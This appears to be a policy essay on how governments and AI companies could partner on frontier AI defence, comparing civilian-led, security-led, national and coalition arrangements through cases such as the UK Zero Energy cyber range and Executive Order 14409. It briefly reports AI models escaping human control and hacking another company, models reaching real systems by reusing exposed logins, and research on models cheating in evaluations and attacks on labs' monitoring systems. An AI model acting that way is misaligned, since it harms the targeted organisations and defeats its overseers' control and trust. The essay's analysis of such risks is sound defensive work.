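# Public-private partnerships for frontier AI defence: civilian and coalition models

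## What is defence against frontier AI, and why would it take a partnership?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them. Training a model produces an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Many companies therefore keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch for misuse and cut customers off. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models, run them privately and retrain them.

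AI defence means finding out what hostile actors or uncontrolled AI systems could do with frontier AI, and preparing countermeasures. It does not include the armed forces' own use of AI, for instance in autonomous weapons. It also covers more than the safety of commercial models. Companies and public institutes already check those models before release, for example by testing whether a chatbot will help a user make a pathogen, and the same people and methods can serve AI defence. But these checks don't cover a model that a hostile government might train on virology papers or military data, without safeguards. Defenders would want to know what such a model could do before encountering it.

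### The missions

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) sets out an agenda for this work, in which governments judge threats, build countermeasures, prepare society and cope with uncertainty about the technology. Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, wrote it for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Their co-authors were Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, and Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government.

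Judging threats covers hostile use and loss of control. Hostile use means what the worst people and governments could do with the best models, including models quite unlike any that companies in democratic countries are developing. Loss of control means that a highly capable model pursues aims nobody intended and people cannot stop it. Loss of control is no longer purely theoretical. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models trained to probe for software flaws had escaped human control and hacked another company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real computer systems during security tests that summer. Most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

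To learn what an enemy could build, evaluators have to build some of it themselves. They take an advanced model and push it to do the most harmful things it can, a practice known as capability elicitation. Zelikow and colleagues expect that defenders will also design and train models for their capacity to do terrible harm. They call this "morally challenging" and defend it on two grounds. Countermeasures may depend on it, much as vaccines depend on scientists handling the pathogen in a high-security laboratory. And a team that has built such a model will recognise the signs that somebody else is building one, so it can tell intelligence agencies where to look.

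The comparison with laboratories offers limited comfort, because evaluators would be making what a thief would most want to steal. The same authors concede that attempts to improve oversight of highly risky research have been disappointing, even in the United States. They propose strict security, citing RAND researchers who described a top level of protection, Security Level 5, and judged that it "does not seem feasible without significant government assistance". If nobody can reach that level, building harmful models to study them could add to the danger.

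Countermeasures will probably need frontier AI too. They may also need data that only governments hold, such as classified intelligence, police records and sensor readings. Somebody would then have to retrain a company's model on that data or combine the two in some other way. Preparedness is a looser category, covering whatever helps society withstand an attack. Zelikow and colleagues single out cyberattacks, because AI can make less-skilled attackers more productive, and biological threats, because they judged the United States poorly prepared for them despite the Covid-19 pandemic.

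The remaining mission is based on the history of technology. Even the inventors of the computer expected it to have very limited uses. Nobody can list the dangers of AI in advance either, so the four authors want governments to be able to evaluate them independently, starting with experiments on existing models. They also suggest a playbook of options for when AI systems begin to speed up the development of better ones.

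They call the minimum version of this a "base camp". The summit is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that reaches or exceeds the upper limits of human ability across all or most kinds of thinking. A government at base camp can evaluate the worst dangers and give warning in time for countermeasures. It can do this without having decided who should build AGI, or whether the state should own, sponsor or steer the attempt, so people who disagree about AGI can still agree on defence.

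Defending against frontier AI is not entirely separate from building it. Evaluators need models as good as an enemy's, so they need better models whenever the frontier advances, and some of the companies that supply them are trying to build the most advanced AI themselves. Zelikow and colleagues accept part of this when they write that governments have an indirect interest in the profits and investment of the companies on which they rely.

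### The network test of December 2026

Evaluators can measure the danger from AI cyberattacks fairly directly by building a mock company network, known as a cyber range, and letting a model attack it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of a civilian department, has done this since before the current generation of models. In April 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, became the first to complete an AISI range that imitated a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

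*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the branch of British intelligence that advises on cyber security, reviewed the design. AISI then had three OpenAI models attempt the range without human help.

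| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

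The test conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Testing without safeguards makes sense for AI defence, since an enemy with a stolen or home-made model would have none. The missing security team is a bigger gap, because evasion is the skill that alert defenders would test most. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a private evaluation of the earlier Astra model, that model managed only 52% on evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also consistently exploited serious flaws across a range of targets but had no success against fully hardened ones.

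AISI nevertheless said that its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Together, the two evaluations support the slightly narrower claim that these models can take over a well-built network that nobody is guarding for a few hundred dollars.

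Real attacks have risen more slowly than the test scores. In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had still seen no comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

### Why neither side could do the work alone

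Zero Energy took both a government and a company. AISI designed the network and judged the outcome, and the model it tested from 10 to 13 November was a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released. Two years earlier Zelikow and colleagues had argued that most AI defence would have to work in some such way, through a public-private partnership. That is a lasting arrangement in which government and companies share work, resources and obligations for a public purpose while the companies stay private. Their argument comes down to four premises:

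1. Defenders must be able to work with models at least as capable as an enemy's.
2. Governments lack the capital, staff and know-how to build such models.
3. Companies lack the classified intelligence that would tell them what enemies are attempting.
4. Companies have no commercial reason to study what an enemy might build.

Much defence doesn't need a frontier model. The NCSC wrote that none of the weaknesses involved in the attacks it saw in November were new, so ordinary security work would have stopped many of those attacks. But access to the best models matters a great deal for judging what is coming, and the Zero Energy results are good evidence of this. Evaluators who had only GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen it fail every time and might well have concluded that a network like this one was safe from AI.

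Zelikow and colleagues see "no prospect in the foreseeable future" that public institutions will match the AI companies' money, workforce and accumulated knowledge. The most plausible public alternative is the American national laboratories, government research centres with long experience of secret work. When the essay appeared, the Department of Energy planned to expand secure computing at two of them, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Lawrence Livermore in California. Such a laboratory could store classified data, guard dangerous models and retrain a model supplied by a company. It could also retrain an open-weight model without anyone's cooperation.

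On any likely budget, a laboratory could not train a frontier model and then a better one a few months later while companies outbid it for staff. A government that spent on a wartime scale might manage it. The essay favours investing in the laboratories but still leaving most of the work to companies. Evaluation is more within governments' reach. In 2024 its authors described the AI safety institutes as underfunded and in their infancy, but by December 2026 one of the institutes had produced a demanding test of the best models in the world. The know-how governments still lack is mainly how to build the models.

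Companies' lack of access to intelligence is hard to dispute, because they cannot see classified reports unless a government shares them. The point about commercial motives is much easier to challenge, because in April 2026 a company organised a large defensive effort itself.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could discover and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and decided against a general release. Instead, it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). They were to find and repair flaws in that software before attackers had similar tools, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security,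 that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. In October it moved the members into a wider programme in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

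Anthropic ran the project itself, though it talked to US officials throughout, so companies do sometimes have reason to take on defensive work. Cyber defence has paying customers. Once the free credits ran out, partners could keep using the model at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. There is no commercial market for a study of what a hostile state's biological weapons model could do. The premise about commercial motives therefore applies to that kind of study but not to much of cyber security.

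Glasswing also ran into trouble with repairs. In November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and only 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The count understates repairs across the whole project. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, whose code is public, and omits repairs that partners like Microsoft or Cisco make quietly in their own products.

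Still, Anthropic had said in June that the bottleneck was verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, and that work depends partly on volunteers outside the company who maintain free software. At the launch, Anthropic wrote that "no one organization can solve these cybersecurity problems alone". It suggested that an independent body bringing together the private and public sectors might be the best place for such work in the medium term.

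Even where the premises hold, they show only that governments and companies need things from each other. A government could try to buy what it needs under ordinary contracts. Zelikow and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because the work needs heavy investment that annual budgets make risky, and because the companies would want more than money in return.

### Open-weight models from abroad

Restricting access to Mythos worked as a safeguard because customers used the model through computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up that control. Users can remove the safeguards and retrain the model on malicious data, and nobody sees what they do with it. The developer cannot recall the model if a danger is discovered later. Users may also make it more capable than it was when evaluators tested it. For these reasons, Zelikow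 and colleagues want an independent evaluation before anyone publishes frontier weights, and a presumption against release without one.

A government can ask that of companies under its own jurisdiction, but it has little power over developers abroad. In 2024 the four authors already thought that the world's best open-weight model might be Chinese. They pointed to Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which had outperformed Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on a broad range of tests. Even if every American and British company agreed to flawless safeguards, an attacker could use the best foreign open-weight model, so the agreement would delay attackers only for as long as that model lagged behind the frontier. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards.

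Attackers already use this route. Martin reported that the NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. Domestic restrictions still help, because a company that publishes its model weights or lets thieves copy them gives foreign rivals a shortcut. But Zelikow and colleagues expect such restrictions only to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, and they conclude that a partnership would be even more necessary without effective restrictions.

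With early access to the best models, defenders in that world could learn what attackers will be able to do some months later, and would have until then to repair what they can. Evidence from Glasswing suggests that finding flaws is quicker than fixing them, so repairs would take up most of that time.

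## Are "civilian" and "coalition" rival models?

"Civilian" describes which part of a government leads a partnership and "coalition" describes which governments take part, so a partnership can be civilian, a coalition, both or neither. A civilian department, such as one for commerce or science, runs a civilian-led partnership, while a military or intelligence agency runs a security-led one. In a coalition model, several allied governments join in the sensitive work itself, while in a national model one government works with companies under its own jurisdiction.

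In a civilian-led partnership, a civilian body sets the priorities and has the final say, but security agencies can still take part. British intelligence, for example, reviewed the design of Zero Energy, although AISI is a civilian body. Zelikow and colleagues described a similar arrangement in Washington, where a presidential memorandum of October 2024 made the US AI Safety Institute a hub that could also do classified work with the security agencies.

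### The four combinations

| | National | Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian-led | The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre agrees to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (May 2026) | The US and British AI safety institutes jointly test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release (October 2024) |
| Security-led | A US order lets the head of the National Security Agency decide which models count as dangerous hackers (June 2026) | The cyber security agencies of five allied countries issue a joint warning about frontier AI (June 2026) |

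The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none, and evaluators from across the government may take part. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

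The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, shares the work with the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security under the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). But the NSA's director decides which models the order covers, and NIST has only a consulting role. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to those models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

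The joint warning is the weakest fit in the table, because issuing a statement together takes much less cooperation than testing a model together. It came from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the leaders of the alliance's cyber security agencies expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months. At least some of these leaders work for intelligence services. CyberScoop found an NSA director among the signatories, and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), identified itself as part of the country's signals intelligence agency.

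### One biological weapons test under each design

Suppose a company has finished a model but not released it, and governments want to know whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The answers below are extrapolated from the nearest real cases.

| | Civilian, national | Civilian, coalition | Security-led, national | Security-led, coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be in the room? | Civilian testers and experts from other agencies of one government | Testers from each country's civilian institute | One country's officials with security clearance | Several countries' officials with security clearance |
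| Who holds the weights? | The company, plus a secure government system if testers use secret data | The company | The company and a secure government system | The company and a secure system in one of the countries |
| Which secret data can testers use? | Whatever other agencies lend them | Each country's own, in its own tests | The agency's own | Whatever each ally agrees to share |
| Who sees the result? | The government and the company | Both institutes and the company, apart from secret parts | The agency, which gives the company a version it may read | The allied agencies, which give the company a version it may read |
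| Who can publish it? | The institute, without secret or proprietary parts | Each institute, for its own findings | The agency | The agencies, if they all agree |

The weights usually stay where they are, because testers can question a model over the internet without having a copy. Tech Policy Press observes that American frontier models typically run on servers in the United States, so only access to them crosses borders. But a question can itself reveal a secret. If an official asks for help with a particular step in growing a pathogen, anyone who reads the log learns that the step matters. Testers who want to ask such questions need the model on a computer system approved for secret work.

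The UK government said that only governments can run national security evaluations because these require "very sensitive knowledge". An American test of Anthropic's Claude shows how an agency can use that knowledge without giving it to a company. From April 2024, experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, tried to draw dangerous information out of the model. Anthropic believed that this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

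After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs written at a classification level the company's staff could read. Anthropic turned the list into a filter, which caught 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries in a trial on made-up conversations, with no false alarms. The NNSA belongs to the civilian Department of Energy, but it handled information much as the security-led national design would, giving the company something it could use while keeping the underlying secrets classified.

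The civilian coalition has a direct precedent in the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which covered biology. Staff from US AISI and UK AISI tested the model during a limited period and shared their findings with Anthropic before the release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The institutes helped each other with methods and interpretation but ran separate tests. US AISI used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that the model without extra tools did significantly worse than human experts in every area except reading tables. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

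The UK AI Safety Institute published nothing about its own biology findings. It followed the policy in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), keeping its methods confidential and releasing only a selection of results, with restrictions on proprietary and national security information. NIST reported that the institutes used the same arrangement for OpenAI's o1 model, again including biology. A civilian coalition can therefore work without pooling its members' secrets, and being civilian doesn't guarantee that the public will learn what it finds.

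A civilian lead can also do classified work. The October 2024 memorandum directed the US institute and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to consult the Department of Defense and plan classified tests of whether models could help create biological threats. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) noted that the plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. A military agency would probably find it harder to reassure foreign governments on that point. But the same lead may not suit every threat. According to Lawfare, the memorandum assigned testing for cyber threats to the NSA.

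No published test resembles the security-led coalition. Such a coalition could help testers ask better questions, because one ally may know about a foreign weapons programme that the others have missed. But it would probably exclude many of the company's own engineers, and any ally could block publication.

### Does a civilian lead help a coalition?

Zelikow and colleagues discuss the two choices together, and they see a connection between them. Their argument has four steps:

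1. The AI companies' talent and supply chains are multinational, so AI defence should be a coalition effort.
2. The habits and laws of national security work obstruct multinational work.
3. A civilian lead reflects a wider range of concerns and helps to sustain political support in a coalition.
4. A civilian lead therefore suits a coalition.

They state the conclusion tentatively. They write that a civilian lead "may" have these benefits and that they are "reluctant to second-guess" governments that had already chosen one.

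Skilled people can choose where they work, and Zelikow and colleagues think that enough of them must believe "their mission makes many countries safer". This is a good reason to let foreign engineers take part, but a weaker reason to bring in foreign governments, since a country can let people of many nationalities work on its own programme.

Supply chains support the conclusion even less. Zelikow and colleagues list the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel as the countries that dominate AI hardware outside China. The list doesn't include Britain, yet they want the core coalition to grow out of the American and British institutes, with the hardware producers in a separate and larger suppliers' group. Dependence on Dutch or Taiwanese technology is a reason to cooperate on chips, but it doesn't follow that Dutch or Taiwanese officials should attend a biological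 weapons test.

The essay is right that security rules obstruct multinational work, but this objection applies to civilian agencies as well as security agencies. Its example is the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on exporting military technology. Such export controls restrict what foreigners may receive whichever agency is in charge, and a civilian department can impose them.

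On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The policy analysts Graylin and Rosenwasser call the order the first US export control on an AI model. Its legal basis is unsettled, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Still, the order came from the same department that houses CAISI.

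Britain's civilian institute, AISI, then lost access to new American models for a time. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a newspaper report that the administration had dropped the request by 11 October. In November AISI was testing an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra. CAISI and AISI were civilian bodies throughout, so their civilian status doesn't explain the request or its reversal.

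Intelligence alliances are also evidence against the second step. The Five Eyes began with cooperation on signals intelligence, mainly during the Second World War, and its members still share some of their most sensitive information. The members' cyber agencies issued their joint warning ten days after the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from Anthropic's models. Zelikow and colleagues think the alliance offers lessons about building trust across borders, though they don't want its membership to be the default for AI defence.

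But an intelligence alliance connects officials who already have security clearance, while much of AI defence has to happen inside companies with staff from all over the world. Some of them could not get clearance, or would not want to work for a foreign intelligence service. The argument about security rules is therefore more convincing as a warning about the companies' workforce than as a claim that security agencies can't cooperate with allies.

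The last consideration is political support, where the evidence is thin but fairly favourable. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their civilian AI institutes, agreeing to share information about frontier risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). A civilian institute can discuss technical standards and the resilience of society with allies, as well as threats, and can publish some of its work. Voters and parliaments may find a partnership between such institutes easier to accept than one between intelligence services, although nobody has compared the two for AI.

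Some of the political benefit comes from including allies, whoever leads. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership, and argues that this could be more legitimate and secure than a project run by a large company or a single state. The argument depends on allied membership, so it could still hold if a security agency ran the American part.

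A government that puts a civilian agency in charge doesn't necessarily want to work with allies, either. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 serve American purposes, including helping the US government better understand what AI can do and how countries are competing in it. A government could pursue these purposes without involving any allies.

Civilian leadership and coalitions therefore do not have to go together, since there are civilian-led national partnerships and security-led coalitions. They may tend to go together in work inside companies, where civilian institutes ran both of the joint tests described here, but two tests by the same pair of countries cannot establish that. The link is mostly a political judgement about which arrangement allied governments, companies and their staff will accept, and it matters only if the leading government wants allies involved. Within about three weeks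 in the autumn of 2026, the White House changed its mind about involving allies, without changing who led the testing.

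## Should a civilian or a security agency lead?

Britain and the United States both began with civilian leadership. Britain's AI Safety Institute started evaluating frontier models in November 2023, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. An American executive order that year set up a counterpart in the Department of Commerce, under NIST, which works mainly on measurement and technical standards. A year later, officials in both countries had begun to see how demanding the defensive mission would be. Zelikow and colleagues found that these officials still preferred to keep the civilian institutes in the lead.

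### The institutes and their new names

Most of the American government's knowledge about weapons and hostile states lay outside the Commerce Department. The national security memorandum of October 2024 tried to solve this problem by making the institute a hub for the agencies that had this knowledge. A month later the institute set up a task force, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute chaired it, and the first members included the NSA, the Defense Department's AI office, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. Members were to lend experts and equipment, and to develop tests and assess risks together. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

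TRAINS is the clearest American example of a civilian lead with security agencies inside it. Its weakness is that the institute leading it is part of the Commerce Department and cannot order the NSA to share secrets or lend specialists. The arrangement works only as long as the other agencies want to cooperate or the White House makes them.

Both countries changed their institutes in 2025. In February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) but kept it in the same civilian department. The government said that AISI would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

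The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, as CDO Magazine reported in *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). CAISI was to be the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. It kept testing models, though many people had expected it to drop safety work and help speed up AI instead, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the director's job after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him.

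The agreements that CAISI, the civilian centre, signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 allowed for testing in classified environments. The three companies had therefore agreed to let CAISI do some of that testing a month before the White House handed a large part of model testing to other agencies.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gives the design of the model reviews to three bodies: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security. They had 60 days to design a process with these steps:

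1. The government tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks and sets a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model still under development crosses the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department.
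4. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, to strengthen the cyber security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release. The order rules out any mandatory licence or prior approval for new models, so a developer can formally decline to take part, but may not be able to in practice. The tests are classified. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require anyone to disclose them to the public.

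Two of the three designers are civilian, but the NSA has the final say on which models the process covers, so this is a security-led partnership. NIST, and therefore CAISI, has a weaker position than the word "consultation" suggests, because the order requires the three bodies to consult the Commerce Department about the design but does not require the NSA's director to consult it on the threshold decision.

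The order was a partial break with earlier policy. It covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control, and the October 2024 memorandum had already assigned cyber testing to the NSA. But the NSA's judgement now determines which models the government asks to see first, and so affects when a company's customers get them.

The same order also told the Treasury, a civilian department, to lead a clearinghouse with help from the NSA, CISA and industry. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the findings and distribute patches, which is the work that delayed Project Glasswing. The White House was evidently willing to split the lead, giving repairs to a civilian department and the judging of models to an intelligence agency.

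### The secret framework

The agencies' deadline for the voluntary framework was 1 August, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The White House finished it that month but decided not to publish it, so what outsiders know comes from press reports. Companies can submit closed models, whose weights they keep private, for government review on agreed security terms. The framework does not restrict open-weight models once they are public, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*.

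Leaving out open-weight models makes some sense, since a Chinese developer would have no reason to join a scheme for winning the US government's favour. But it means the NSA's reviews cover only models that companies can still control. Models that an attacker could download and retrain need a different sort of attention, and the government had not decided who would provide it.

Soon afterwards the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, access could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on a government system or using it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any company had yet handed over an unreleased model.

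Kosiba was talking about using AI as well as evaluating it. A second directive in June, a memorandum to the national security agencies, told them to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with the industry and get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. It also encouraged them to buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that the agencies were to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. Within the same month, the NSA thus became the companies' customer, the protector of their secrets and the evaluator of their models.

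In October the White House moved further in this direction. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He chose Jay Clayton to lead it. As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

### What was left for CAISI

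CAISI kept a role, though a smaller one. By late 2026 it had been renamed again, this time using "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its duties. The centre remains the industry's main contact for testing. It leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including cyber, biological and chemical ones, and assesses foreign models for hidden flaws. It also works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests.

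CAISI's freedom to publish came into dispute within days of the June order. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see.

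If there was a pause, it was not complete, because NIST lists several later publications by the centre, including advice on handling incidents during AI training and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The centre also assessed GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the centre and AISI assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July and published the findings before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

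Every model named in those later assessments is Chinese. The assessments are useful for AI defence and fill part of the gap that the secret framework leaves. But Americans could read their government's findings about Moonshot's model while the reviews of American models were not public.

### How Britain connects its institute to the security services

Before the American memorandum, Britain had also set up a process for bringing its security services into AI testing. Zelikow and colleagues thought in 2024 that Britain might be further along in carrying out sensitive evaluations. The civilian institute has stayed at the centre of the arrangement since then.

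British and American intelligence agencies reportedly got access to Claude Mythos Preview by different routes. The NSA's British counterparts confirmed that they had access through AISI, according to Free Press Journal's *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. The NSA was reportedly one of the unnamed organisations to which Anthropic gave the model directly. British companies and ministries can therefore look to one institute as the government's contact with Anthropic, while Washington has at least two such contacts.

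AISI has also kept publishing. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of tests in fields that matter for national security. In July 2026 alone, AISI published the joint study of Kimi K3, work on models that cheat in evaluations, and early lessons from attacking the systems AI companies use to monitor their own models. The Zero Energy results, on two of OpenAI's best models, followed in December. AISI still withholds what it considers dangerous, as it did with its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

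Companies have put up with this. In 2025 AISI agreed a research partnership with Google DeepMind that included shared data and joint publications, and it deepened its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian AI company. One reason may be that AISI cannot hold up a release. A bad result can embarrass a company, but a decision by the NSA's director can change its launch plans. British experience is therefore good evidence that a civilian institute can both do classified work and publish, but weaker evidence that companies would be as open with a civilian body that had more power over them.

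### The case for a security agency

Security agencies have intelligence that evaluators need. An agency that intercepts a hostile government's messages may learn which weapons that government is trying to build and can design a test around that information the same week, while a civilian institute has to wait for someone to share it. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

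Security agencies also have secure buildings, staff who are already vetted, and experience in catching spies. This matters because the evaluators would hold models that a hostile state would want to steal. NIST has never had to guard anything comparable on a large scale.

Skill is the most disputed advantage of a security agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the people and technical ability to test the best models and handle a sudden encryption crisis. The argument rests on events in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

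In early December the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption, and then issued detailed guidance. OpenAI and Anthropic then disclosed that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. VandeHei reports that the administration had asked the companies to pause this research, partly for fear that China would steal it. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause the research (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

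It is hard to think of a civilian agency that could have judged those mathematical results as well as the NSA, which employs people to break codes. But the case supports a narrower conclusion than VandeHei's, because code-breaking is the NSA's speciality and the agency has no similar advantage in virology. Even in cyber security, Britain's civilian institute built Zero Energy with some outside help. A government can give a civilian institute this kind of skill if it is willing to fund it and lend staff. The NSA is not the natural leader for American cyber tests, but it is the best one available because the United States has chosen to provide less of this support.

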